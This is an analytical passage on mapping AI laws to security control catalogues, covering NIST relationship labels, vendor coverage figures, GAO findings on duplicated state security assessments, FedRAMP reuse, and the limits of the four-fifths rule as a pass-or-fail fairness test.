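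Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory mapping for documents that are very similar, such as two versions of one standard, where few pairs of requirements merely intersect. They recommend supportive mapping for items of similar or strongly related kinds, such as security requirements and the outcomes they help achieve. Bare crosswalks suit documents that are weakly related, or mappers who have little time. On this advice, a mapping between an AI law and a security catalogue should mostly be supportive, because statutes and catalogues rarely divide their subject in the same way.

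### What each relationship lets a company conclude

We can treat a requirement as the set of things it requires. Suppose a law requires a company to record failed logins and keep the records for a year, and a control requires both plus a weekly review. The control includes everything the law requires, so a company that meets the control also meets the law, but a company that meets only the law may have skipped the weekly review.

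The same reasoning gives the inferences for the other labels.

| Relation of the control to the legal duty | If the company meets the control | If the company fails the control |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | It meets the duty | It fails the duty |
| Superset | It meets the duty | It may still meet the duty |
| Subset | It meets part of the duty | It fails the duty |
| Intersects | It meets the shared part only | It may still meet the duty |
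| Supports, as an example | It has made some progress, of unknown size | It may still meet the duty another way |
| Supports, as integral or preceding | It has made some progress, of unknown size | It fails the duty |
| Bare link | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

A company can count a control as full compliance with a duty only if the link between them is "equal" or "superset". The evidence must also cover the right system and period, since showing that a bank's payroll software meets a control doesn't show that its credit model does.

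The labels can also mislead a reader who does not know whether the mapper compared the requirements' wording or their effect. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer*, which documents a data format for controls, compares a requirement to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, with a requirement to implement TLS 1.2 or above. NIST labels the first a subset of the second when comparing wording, because the second demands everything the first does and also specifies versions. It labels the first a superset when comparing effect, because four versions of TLS would satisfy the first and only two would satisfy the second.

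Both labels are defensible because each added demand reduces the number of ways to comply. But software that treated "superset" as meaning "includes all of the other requirement's demands" would wrongly record a company running the outdated TLS 1.0 as meeting the stricter requirement.

NIST's own examples differ on this point. Scarfone and colleagues also use effect as the rationale when they compare a requirement to manage and protect physical access with one only to manage it, but in that example the more demanding requirement is the superset. Anyone who relies on these labels should therefore check whether they compare what the requirements demand or the ways of complying with them.

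### Why links cannot simply be chained

A hub catalogue connects two laws through a control that both link to. It is tempting to conclude that the laws must therefore overlap, but they may not. Suppose that A and C are laws, B is the control between them, and each number stands for one demand:

- A = {1, 2, 3}: list the personal data used, set retention periods, describe the system's purpose.
- B = {3, 4, 5}: describe the system's purpose, test its accuracy, compare its results between groups.
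- C = {5, 6}: compare results between groups, notify applicants.

A and B share demand 3, and B and C share demand 5, but A and C share nothing. A company that did everything in A would not thereby meet any of C's demands. Yet A and C would appear related in a bare crosswalk, or in one that labelled both links "intersects".

If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided that both links compare the same thing. Chains of "supports" links are less reliable. Staff training may support fairness testing, and fairness testing may support reasonable care, but a lender that trained its staff and never tested for fairness would have little evidence of reasonable care to show a court. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

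NIST runs a public catalogue of mappings with a tool that finds two-step links automatically. NIST's *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes these links as neither verified nor authoritative. It adds that even when two items are marked "equal", implementing one does not necessarily mean complying with the other. A mapper's "equal" is a judgement that two texts are close enough for some purpose, so unlike equality between sets, it may not carry over from one link to the next. If one mapper compared meaning and another compared effect, the small differences that each accepted could add up.

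Two-step links are still useful for finding material. Keller and colleagues start from a requirement in SP 800-171, follow its link to the SP 800-53 control on component inventories, and arrive at four items in the Cybersecurity Framework. An analyst can then read those four closely instead of searching the whole framework.

In *AppSec Core*, Farinha (2026) linked items from many standards to a hub, a model of software security with 75 objectives, and then tested those links. One of the standards, NIST's guide to secure software development, lists related items in other documents for each of its tasks. If the hub works, a task and the item NIST pairs it with should lead to the same objective.

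Of the 138 pairs of requirements that NIST had published as related, 42.8% had the same main objective, compared with 8.7% when Farinha shuffled the pairs at random. Counting secondary objectives, 70.3% shared at least one, compared with 21.2% by chance. The hub therefore carried real information, but a search through its objectives would have missed about three in ten of the relationships NIST had published. The true share missed may be higher, because Farinha had used an earlier run of the same test to correct some of the links.

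### Coverage percentages

Vendors often summarise a crosswalk as a percentage. TheArtOfService, a company that sells compliance tools, publishes two such figures for how much of Colorado's 2024 Act the NIST AI RMF covers. They are only an example of the method here, and other vendors may do better.

TheArtOfService's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act (proposed SB 24-205) vs NIST AI Risk Management* gives the first figure, 32%, because 6 of the vendor's 19 items for the Act link directly to the NIST framework. Its *Does NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) cover Colorado Artificial* gives the second, 63%, by adding six items that connect to the framework only through a third standard. The vendor lists the two groups separately, explaining that blending them "would present a two-hop inference as a verified fact", but its headline figure blends them.

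Both figures also change if we leave out the six of the 19 items that impose no duty on a company. These are the definition of algorithmic discrimination, the Act's scope, the exemption for small deployers, the affirmative defence, and the Attorney General's powers to enforce the Act and to make rules.

| What counts as covered | All 19 items | The 13 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links | 6 (32%) | 5 (38%) |
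| Direct and two-step links | 12 (63%) | 11 (85%) |

These percentages don't measure compliance. The developer's and deployer's duties of reasonable care both appear among the items that a user of the NIST framework already has. Each is linked to an item on understanding, managing and documenting an organisation's legal requirements on AI, but a lender could document those requirements perfectly and never test its model. The impact assessment is linked to an item on choosing how to measure risks, which is one step in an assessment.

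The vendor says a mapped control means "the two standards ask for the same thing", which is wrong in both cases. It also warns that a mapping does not show compliance, and says it has checked only 531 of its 332,959 mappings, about 0.16%, against the source documents. A customer who read only the headline could easily miss these caveats. The Unified Control Framework's figure of 13 out of 14 has a similar weakness, because it counts every requirement that has a linked control, whether or not the control would satisfy it.

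Missing links are not reliable evidence either. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference* warns readers not to infer anything from what a mapping leaves out, since they cannot tell how complete it is. The NIST framework calls for processes through which affected people can appeal a system's outcomes, but the vendor lists explanations, corrections and appeals for rejected consumers as new work that nothing in the framework covers. A company that trusted the list might duplicate an appeals process it already had.

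### Three Colorado duties, labelled

A more careful mapping would compare each duty with a specific control and state how the two are related. The table does this for three duties that the 2024 Act places on deployers.

| Duty | Control | Relation of the control to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Tell people when AI is involved in decisions about them | Subset |
| Notice before a decision | The same control, with the Act's contents and timing added | Equal |
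| Impact assessment | Privacy impact assessment | Intersects |
| Reasonable care | Fairness testing | Supports, as an example |

The duty to give notice has definite contents, so set relations work well for it. A general control on disclosure omits some of what the Act required, such as the system's purpose and the deployer's contact details. Once the company adds the missing contents and the deadline to the control, an assessor who finds the control satisfied can also conclude that the company gave proper notice.

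A privacy impact assessment shares some contents with Colorado's assessment, such as a description of the system's input data. It may not cover whether the system rejects older applicants more often, and it may cover things that Colorado's law did not, such as how long the company keeps personal data. "Intersects" is correct but not very informative, so the mapper should list the shared parts.

A control that copied Colorado's list of contents would be equal to the duty in wording, but it would be equal in effect only if companies that followed it produced the analysis of discrimination risk that the Act called for. The Act's test for reusing an assessment done under another law was looser than any of NIST's set-theory labels.

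Reasonable care is harder to label because it has no fixed list of demands to compare with a control's. What it requires depends on the system, the people affected and what the company knows or should foresee. "Subset" would mean that every careful company runs the fairness test, but a company with six applicants a year could learn little from one and might do better to review each decision by hand. "Superset" would mean that running the test is all that care requires, even if the company ignores the result. "Equal" would combine both errors, and "intersects" would imply a definite overlap, which nobody could specify.

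"Supports" avoids these problems because it means only that testing can contribute to reasonable care. Adding the property "example of" means that a company might show care in another way. For a large lender, some form of testing may be integral to reasonable care, so a mapper could give the same control different properties for different companies.

The "supports" label is limited, because no number of such links amounts to a finding that the company was careful. None of NIST's labels expresses the 2024 Act's presumption of reasonable care either. Scarfone and colleagues let mappers create their own styles where the existing ones do not fit, and "creates a rebuttable presumption of" would be a useful addition for legal mappings. The Secure Controls Framework, which uses set relations for its links to laws, could add "supports" for standards of conduct.

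### Putting links in a machine-readable format

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language, or OSCAL, is a format for storing control catalogues, assessment plans and assessment results as structured data. American agencies use it for SP 800-53, and *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) notes that Germany's federal cybersecurity office also publishes its basic security catalogue in OSCAL. Version 1.2.0, which SourceForge (2025) dates to 12 December 2025, added a model for mappings.

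Each OSCAL mapping records the two requirements, their relationship and the rationale. It can also record who made the link, by what method and with how much confidence. NIST expects accurate mappings to save money by letting assessors infer results for one standard from evidence they collected for another. A program could apply the rules in the table of inferences. For example, if one requirement is satisfied, the program could infer that the other is too when their relationship is "equal", but not when it is "intersects". The program would need the rationale as well as the label, as the TLS example shows.

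Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose using OSCAL for AI laws in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the accompanying software. Their proposal adds 16 fields, including a threshold, the reason for it, the risk it addresses and what happens if the system fails. One of their controls stops the training of a credit model if the ratio between the rates for men and women falls below 0.8, and its stated reason is the four-fifths guideline.

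The fields make such choices visible, which is an improvement on a spreadsheet with one column for each law. But in the trial on credit data, the threshold was 0.80 for sex and 0.50 for age, and the format accepts either value. The paper also gives two ratios for sex. The ratio in its table of results is 0.818, which passes, and the ratio in its breakdown by group is 0.787, which would fail. The software checks that its files follow the OSCAL format, but this check cannot show which ratio to use.

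The paper's own crosswalk between the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF links requirements without stating how they relate. For example, it links the EU's duty of human oversight to ISO's transparency controls. Telling reviewers how a system works may help them override it, so "supports" would be a reasonable label for this link. Without a label, a reader could take the link to mean that meeting one requirement satisfies the other.

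### How often mappers agree

The inferences are only as good as the labels, which depend on judgement. Researchers usually test such judgements by having several people make them separately. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the labels are, because some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each approved 90% of links at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the two reviewers each approved 90% of links and agreed 85% of the time, their kappa would be only about 0.17.

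In *PrivDev* (2026), people judged links between types of data in software and terms in a privacy vocabulary, and the level of agreement varied widely with the measure used. They agreed on 72.1% of judgements, but a chance-corrected score similar to kappa was only 0.251, while a statistic less sensitive to lopsided answers was 0.877. The paper treats agreement as a sign that the links are plausible, not that a company using them complies with privacy law.

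People agree more easily on whether a document covers a topic than on whether two documents require the same thing. In *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people labelled 101 pairs of provisions from life-sciences regulation as agreeing, diverging or silent. Kappa, which measures how well their labels matched, was 0.85 overall and 0.98 for silence, but about 0.8 for agreement and divergence. Both labellers worked on AI products and had no formal regulatory credentials, so specialists might have labelled the pairs differently.

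*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) comes closest to the mapping of AI laws. Three AI safety researchers compared the documents in two pairs of policy documents on 15 topics, scoring their similarity from 0 to 5. The paper describes the researchers' agreement as high, but in 11 of the 30 comparisons their highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. On security, for example, one researcher found that two documents had almost nothing in common, while another found partial overlap. All three worked from the same software-generated summaries, which may have brought their scores closer together.

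Five language models scored the same comparisons, and each differed from the human scores by one to two points on average. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of human scorer. Semitsu and colleagues used openly available models and gave them no worked examples, so stronger models with better instructions might come closer to the human scores.

Language models have done better on security catalogues. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) compared two organisations' policies with 1,007 SP 800-53 controls. Experts first judged each organisation's policies against every control. Software built on a language model then made the same judgements, and its F1 score against the experts' answers was 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for the other. F1 penalises both false matches and missed ones.

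Saha and Shukla distinguish relevance from sufficiency. A policy that calls for regular access reviews is relevant to the control on access reviews, but it is insufficient if it does not state who does them or how often. A crosswalk that only lists links between requirements records relevance but not sufficiency. Saha and Shukla's software improved when it checked for sufficiency as a separate step.

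Finding candidate controls is easier than judging whether they fit. In *SMSI* (2026), the best language model placed a correct SP 800-53 control among its first ten suggestions for about 80% of 94 attack techniques. That would save an expert time, but someone would still have to choose among the ten. *ReCon* (2026) tested eight small open models on whether policies conformed to 93 security controls. The best achieved a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. This result is weak evidence about the much larger models now available.

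Farinha also found that a common way of checking automatic links can be worthless. Earlier papers on the same model reported 97% agreement between its automatic links and those of the Secure Controls Framework. They counted two items as agreeing if both had at least one link in the same broad domain, of which there were ten. Randomly shuffled pairs also scored 97%.

Farinha spot-checked 30 links of each kind and judged 63% of the automatic links and 17% of the hand-reviewed links to be wrong. The sample is small and Farinha was checking his own work, but the figures give a rough idea of how errors build up. If 17% of links are wrong and the errors are independent, both links in a two-step chain are right about 69% of the time. For automatic links, that falls to about 14%. Two correct links can also join requirements that have nothing in common, as with laws A and C.

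## How harmonisation has worked in information security

Harmonisation means making separate rules consistent, so that an organisation subject to several of them can do the work once. Information security is a favourable test of whether a shared catalogue can achieve this, because many American regulators start from SP 800-53 and use its terms. Federal agencies have shared security assessments of cloud services thousands of times, but regulators that oversee the same states and companies have shared much less.

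### Four agencies and one catalogue

The conflicting rules on failed logins described earlier come from GAO's comparison of the security rules that the Medicare agency, the FBI, the IRS and the Social Security Administration set for states that receive their data. GAO compared the rules using 616 of the 1,682 controls and enhancements in the edition of SP 800-53 then in force.

GAO chose those 616 because each leaves a value for the agency to set. It counted an agency's requirement as conflicting if its value differed from the one set by at least one of the other three agencies.

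| | Medicare agency | FBI | IRS | Social Security Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements in the sample | 281 | 118 | 220 | 61 |
| Value conflicts with another agency's | 139 (49%) | 72 (61%) | 131 (60%) | 48 (79%) |
| No other agency has the requirement | 54 (19%) | 24 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 3 (5%) |
| Does not fully follow NIST's guidance | 26 (9%) | 63 (53%) | 22 (10%) | 30 (49%) |

The percentages in the second row probably overstate how far the agencies' rules conflict as a whole, because GAO left out controls with no open value, which cannot have conflicting values. The four agencies' conflicts add up to 390, but fewer than 390 controls were in dispute, because a disagreement between two agencies counts once for each.

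The agencies had understandable reasons for differing. The Social Security Administration has exchanged data with states since the late 1970s, before SP 800-53 existed, so it kept wording that states already knew. The FBI started from NIST's terms, but its advisory board suggested changes. The IRS must follow disclosure limits in tax law. These three agencies acknowledged that they had not coordinated their current requirements with other agencies.

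### Different values

As with failed logins, a state can resolve most of the conflicts that GAO gives as examples by adopting the strictest value.

| Requirement | Medicare agency | FBI | IRS | Social Security Administration | Value that meets all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep audit records | 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 3 years, preferably 7 | 10 years |
| Assess security controls | Every year | Every 3 years | Every year | No frequency set | Every year |
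| Review access policies | Every year | No such requirement | Every 3 years | No such requirement | Every year |
| Scan for vulnerabilities | Monthly | No frequency set | Monthly | No frequency set | Monthly |

The last row is hardly a conflict, since two agencies agree and the other two set no frequency.

Adopting the strictest value can be expensive. A state that kept all its audit records for ten years would store those from its police systems ten times as long as the FBI requires. The alternative, keeping systems apart, also costs money. One state told GAO that the varying requirements forced it to run several separate environments and buy extra hardware and software for them.

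GAO also surveyed the chief information security officers of the states and territories, and 50 of 55 replied. Of these, 38 saw at least moderate variation in the values that agencies set, 34 in the controls that agencies chose, and 29 in how closely agencies followed NIST's wording.

### Different evidence

Two agencies can set the same value for a security control and still require different proof that a state meets it. The IRS tested state systems and compared the results with those it expected. The FBI inspected networks on site but did not scan them. The Social Security Administration used a questionnaire, documents and meetings, and the Medicare agency left states to hire their own assessors.

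State officials said that several agencies had each asked them for the same network diagrams and incident-response policies and held their own interviews about the same password rules. One state reported that assessors interpreted technical controls differently from one agency to the next, and even from one audit to the next. A shared catalogue does not prevent this, because NIST's assessment procedures let assessors choose their methods.

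The table shows what states said each assessment cost them between 2016 and 2018. The first column of figures counts only states that could estimate their hours.

| Assessing agency | States that spent more than 300 staff hours per assessment | Average of states' low and high cost estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare agency | 30 of 40 | $624,000 to $840,000 |
| IRS | 34 of 46 | $212,000 to $418,000 |
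| FBI | 16 of 37 | $77,000 to $155,000 |
| Social Security Administration | 17 of 41 | $34,000 to $62,000 |

The Medicare figures are probably highest because states paid for the assessors themselves. Only 16 to 21 states gave cost estimates for each agency, so the averages are rough. The federal agencies spent about another $45 million over three years, including $31 million at the IRS. These figures don't show what harmonisation would save, since the states would have needed some assessment anyway.

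Companies describe similar duplication. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) summarises two panels with twelve industry representatives. One said as many as seven auditors could ask an organisation in their sector for the same information. A few (GAO's term for two to four people) said compliance took upwards of half their staff's time. These remarks were confidential and came from people whose organisations would benefit from lighter rules, so they are better evidence of the kinds of duplication that occur than of its extent.

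### Regulators who do not accept each other's assessments

Even where values and evidence match, a regulator may insist on making its own assessment. In 2020, none of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments of states with the others, and their officials told GAO they were not comfortable relying solely on another agency's work.

Some of their reasons were practical. The FBI requires states to keep criminal justice data logically separate from other data, so its assessors examined different information from other agencies' assessors. The IRS had once tried to use other agencies' findings, but those findings concerned different systems.

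The IRS also argued that it could not rely only on another agency's assessment, because it has sole statutory authority to oversee how states protect tax data. GAO replied that the IRS could share documents and findings with other agencies and still reach its own conclusions. This would save the state some work, but the state would still face two assessments.

Participants in the 2025 panels said "reciprocity", the mutual acceptance of assessments, had made less progress than any other part of harmonisation. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), a March report on a later panel of seven representatives, gives an example from incident reporting. One participant's sector must already report incidents to its regulator within an hour. A planned rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would require another report within 72 hours. A single report in the first hour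 would meet both deadlines if both agencies accepted it. Otherwise, the company would have to prepare a second report while still dealing with the attack.

GAO made 12 recommendations in 2020, and the agencies had carried out 11 by February 2026. According to GAO, the FBI and the Social Security Administration rewrote their policies to follow SP 800-53 more closely, which removed many of the FBI's differences and most of the Social Security Administration's. The IRS now checks whether it can use another federal assessment instead of doing a full one itself. The Social Security Administration will use an outside assessment that matches its own in scope, depth and breadth. The Medicare agency has revised its policy but still has to document that it consulted the others.

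These changes should help states, but some came slowly even though the agencies already shared a catalogue. The FBI, for example, did not release its revised policy until September 2023, more than three years after GAO's report. GAO's updates describe new policies and procedures but give no new figures for conflicts or staff hours. GAO closed its two recommendations to the White House budget office partly because of a 2024 presidential memorandum that called for harmonisation. The administration paused that work in 2025 and was still reviewing the memorandum in June 2026.

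### Rules for private companies

A second report with the same main title, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, looked for duplication across federal rules for private companies. GAO found 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, covering nine sectors of the economy. Of these, 80 require companies to report at least one of three things: incidents (48 regulations), security plans or other technical information (52), and reviews, audits or assessments (25).

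GAO's summary of the report describes the 80 regulations as having the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation. The method almost guarantees this, because each of the three categories contains at least 25 regulations. A rule on railway security plans would match one on pipeline security plans even if no company ran both a railway and a pipeline. GAO calls the requirements only "potentially" duplicative, and says that sorting them took judgement and that others might not get precisely the same results. Like a bare crosswalk, the count shows which rules are worth comparing, but not whether complying with one would satisfy another.

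The evidence is stronger for financial services, where 15 of the 19 regulations require incident reports. A bank may be subject to several of these, depending on its business, and CISA's rule would add another.

Attempts to fix this have moved slowly. In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security recommended that agencies adopt common deadlines and a common definition of a reportable incident. By May 2026, it had not reported on its progress. A forum meant for coordination between regulators has been inactive since late 2024. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CISA's final rule to existing requirements. On the same day in September 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*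 (Geller, 2026) reported that representatives of three more sectors had told GAO about conflicting and redundant rules.

Harmonisation may also matter less than it used to. Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that AI can take over much of the compliance work that duplicative or burdensome rules create. This is plausible for preparing evidence, because software can convert one set of records into seven auditors' formats. AI would help less for a state whose regulators each insist on their own tests, and it would not change the IRS's view of its legal authority.

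### Shared assessments of cloud services

Agencies have been much more willing to use each other's work when they buy cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which started in 2011, lets a cloud provider be assessed once against security controls based on SP 800-53. Other agencies can then use the resulting documents to authorise the service themselves, which FedRAMP calls reuse.

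An agency that reuses a package still makes its own decision. Under federal guidance, it should consider how old the assessment is, how its own environment differs, how sensitive its data are and how much risk it will accept. It can also ask for extra security measures.

ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, reported 4,573 reuses of authorisations for the 2022 financial year, up from 2,864 the year before. These are probably running totals, because the programme's acting director spoke of more than 4,100 reuses "to date" in ExecutiveGov's *Brian Conrad on FedRAMP automation goals*. At that point 276 companies had certified services, which works out at about 15 reuses per company. Some agencies might not have bought a service if they had needed to assess it themselves, so the number of assessments avoided is probably lower than the number of reuses.

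The first authorisation was hard to get. According to FedRAMP (2025), nearly 90 services were waiting when the programme planned to complete only 50 authorisations in the year. A new service also needed an agency to sponsor it, and could expect the whole process to take two to three years. An industry group pointed out in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used and also relied on others for continuous monitoring. Every agency benefits from a shared assessment, but the sponsor does most of the work, so each has a reason to wait for another to sponsor the service.

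FedRAMP has since become faster. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, announced a record 114 authorisations in the 2025 financial year by July, more than double the previous year's number (GSA, 2025). The agency estimated that an authorisation took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025).

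### From descriptions to measurements

In spring 2025, the programme launched FedRAMP 20x. Providers used to describe their security capabilities in writing, but under 20x they also have to report measurements, called Key Security Indicators. For example, a provider that once described its policy on two-step login might now report the share of accounts that use it.

Measurements could reduce disputes over evidence, because every agency would see the same figure and the provider could update it automatically. Agencies would still have to interpret the figure. If 97% of accounts used two-step login, an agency would need to know whether the other 3% belonged to administrators, who can do the most damage.

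It is too early to tell whether the new approach leads to more reuse. FedRAMP released the full rules only on 24 June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full 20x certification at roughly the old "moderate" level. Seven services had the new entry-level certification, about 26 had pilot certifications, and nearly 100 more products had started the process. FedRAMP said agencies were already using the pilot products widely, but that it lacked the data to show it.

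The record number of authorisations in 2025 is weak evidence for measured indicators. Most of those services must have gone through the older process, because the first full 20x certification came about a year later.

### Whether meeting a catalogue produces security

A shared assessment is only as useful as the checking behind it. Dudley and Burke (2026) investigated FedRAMP's review of one of Microsoft's largest cloud services in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. For years, Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information moving between servers. In 2024, federal reviewers criticised a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and could not vouch for the service's security, but FedRAMP still authorised it. Reuse makes such a decision more serious because every agency that relies on the authorisation is left with the same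 unanswered questions.

In that case, the evidence was incomplete. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) went through three standards line by line, looking for security problems that would remain even if an organisation followed every requirement literally. The standards were the IRS rules for tax data that GAO also studied, the payment card industry's standard and a standard for the electric grid.

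The study found 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of them, confirmed that 36 were present in their own environments, and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The 99 issues they did not assess may be less realistic. The study is good evidence that full compliance can leave serious gaps, but it did not compare compliant organisations with others, so it cannot show how much the standards help.

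The researchers also found no clearly defined process for reporting a security problem in a standard. If a control in a hub catalogue is badly written, every organisation that relies on it for several laws may have the same weakness under all of them, so someone has to be responsible for correcting it.

Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified organisations would be a more direct test, but the results would be hard to interpret. Organisations that seek certification may already care more about security, which would make certification look more effective than it is. They may also hold more valuable data and detect more of the attacks on them, which would make it look less effective.

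There is some evidence that the requirements help. A few participants in GAO's 2025 panels said that it had been difficult to get executives to invest in cybersecurity before federal rules required it. In GAO's 2019 survey of the states, roughly three-quarters or more of the officials who had a view rated each agency's assessments as at least moderately effective. These are opinions, but the state officials had little reason to overrate assessments that took them hundreds of hours. Other panel participants said that compliance took skilled staff away from finding and stopping attacks. Both effects could be real, and duplicate assessments probably add more to the burden than to the benefit.

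### What to expect for AI duties

AI laws start from a worse position because lawmakers have no equivalent of SP 800-53 to take terms from. Colorado's 2026 Act covers "consequential" decisions and California's regulations cover "significant" ones, and the two set different thresholds for how much the technology must contribute to a decision. A company has to work out which of its systems each law covers before it can compare the duties. Security regulators have struggled to agree on what counts as an incident, and agreeing on what counts as discrimination is probably harder.

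Some AI duties should still be easy to combine. Deadlines and retention periods are like the values in the GAO study, so a company can usually send each explanation by the earliest deadline and keep each record for the longest period. Companies should also be able to reuse evidence about the same system. A lender could run one set of tests on its model, covering every group that any of the laws protects, and give each regulator the results it needs.

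Mutual acceptance of impact assessments will probably be the hardest part. The Social Security Administration requires equal scope, depth and breadth, which is considerably stricter than the "reasonably similar" test in Colorado's 2024 Act, even though the assessments involved use largely the same controls. An AI regulator judging a document about a different kind of harm could easily be stricter still. It could also argue, as the IRS does, that its own statute requires it to decide for itself.

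FedRAMP is an encouraging precedent, but it operates under unusual conditions. The agencies that reuse its packages are customers within one government, they need similar information about a service, and federal policy encourages them to share. Colorado's Attorney General, California's privacy agency and the EU's national authorities enforce different laws and answer to different governments. A similar scheme for AI would therefore be most realistic within a single government, for example among federal agencies that buy the same hiring software.

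Harmonisation may also be too slow for laws that change quickly. The FBI needed more than three years to bring its rules closer to SP 800-53, while Colorado repealed its first AI Act two years after the governor signed it. But AI regulators have fewer old rules to protect than the Social Security Administration had. Colorado's rules on explanations are not yet final, so the Attorney General could still let companies use one document to meet both those rules and California's rules on access to information about automated decisions. The document would have to contain everything Colorado requires.

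## Whether non-discrimination can be a pass-or-fail control

Companies can reconcile deadlines and retention periods because each is a value on a single scale. Non-discrimination would fit a catalogue in the same way if someone could write a test for it that was usually right. Statistical tests for discrimination already exist, and some laws require them, so the idea is worth considering seriously.

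### A sample control

A control on hiring software in the style of SP 800-53 might read as follows, with the parameters in italics:

- (a) Every *period*, calculate the *measure* for each of the *groups*, using the *sample*.
- (b) Confirm that every result meets the *threshold*.
- (c) If a result does not meet it, carry out the *response* within the *deadline*.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Period | Three months |
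| Measure | Selection-rate ratio: a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group |
| Groups | Men and women; each racial and ethnic group; applicants under 40, and those 40 or over |
| Sample | Everyone the software screened in the past 12 months |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 |
| Response | Stop using the software until a corrected version passes |
| Deadline | 14 days |

This is much more definite than the Secure Controls Framework's fairness control, because any assessor could recalculate the ratio from the applicant records and get the same figure.

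The threshold is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The sample control leaves out these exceptions because an assessor would need judgement to apply them.

### Three hard cases

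The table applies the control to three invented employers. The last column, z, is the gap between the two selection rates divided by its standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The Supreme Court's rough limit for z in *Hazelwood* was two or three.

| Employer | First group selected | Second group selected | Ratio | Verdict | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few applicants in one group | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 0.75 | Fail | 1.0 |
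| Many applicants in both | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.90 | Pass | 4.7 |
| Perfect predictor | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | Fail | Depends on numbers |

The first employer fails on very weak evidence. If its software treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. One more selection from the second group would have raised the ratio to 0.83, which is a pass. The software may still be biased, but 40 applicants are too few to tell.

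The second employer passes, even though a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. If the second group had been selected at the first group's rate, 300 more of its members would have advanced.

A regulator could fix both cases by failing any employer whose z exceeds two, but significance depends heavily on the number of applicants and does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30% and 29.5% give a z of about 2.4, so the employer would fail because of a gap of half a percentage point. With 40 in each group, an employer could select 12 from one and 5 from the other and pass with a z of 1.9.

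In the third case, the software predicts without error who can do the job. Half of the first group can do it, and 30% of the second group can. The software advances exactly these people and still fails, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.60. More data would only confirm the result. To reach 0.80, the employer could advance 40% of the second group, but a quarter of those advanced could not do the job. Or it could advance only 37.5% of the first group and reject a quarter of its qualified members.

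Real software is never this accurate, and "qualified" usually means something like a good rating from a supervisor. If supervisors underrate the second group, the gap in qualifications is partly an error in the records. An assessor applying the control would see the same ratio whether or not the records were wrong.

### The impossibility results

The perfect predictor is an example of a general conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates. Suppose a tool advances a share *t* of qualified applicants and a share *f* of unqualified ones, and that both shares are the same in each group. If a share *q* of a group is qualified, its selection rate is:

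*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, and in both groups the tool advances qualified people at rate *t* and unqualified people at rate *f*. The groups' selection rates then differ by 0.2(*t* − *f*), so they are equal only if the tool advances unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

By the same formula, such a tool can reach a ratio of 0.80 only if *t* is at most three times *f*. A tool that advanced every qualified applicant would therefore have to advance at least a third of the unqualified ones. In this setting, an employer could pass the control by buying software that is worse at distinguishing qualified applicants from unqualified ones.

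A regulator might respond by testing accuracy instead, but measures of accuracy also conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) considers tools that give each person a probability. Three demands seem reasonable:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified.
- Unqualified people get the same average score in both groups.
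- Qualified people get the same average score in both groups.

The paper proves that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal qualification rates. The reasoning is short. Call the average score of unqualified people *x* and that of qualified people *y*. Calibration makes a group's total score equal to its number of qualified people, so for 100 people in each of our two groups:

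50*x* + 50*y* = 50

70*x* + 30*y* = 30

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. Any real tool will fail at least one of the three requirements here. A perfect tool would meet all three but still fail the four-fifths rule.

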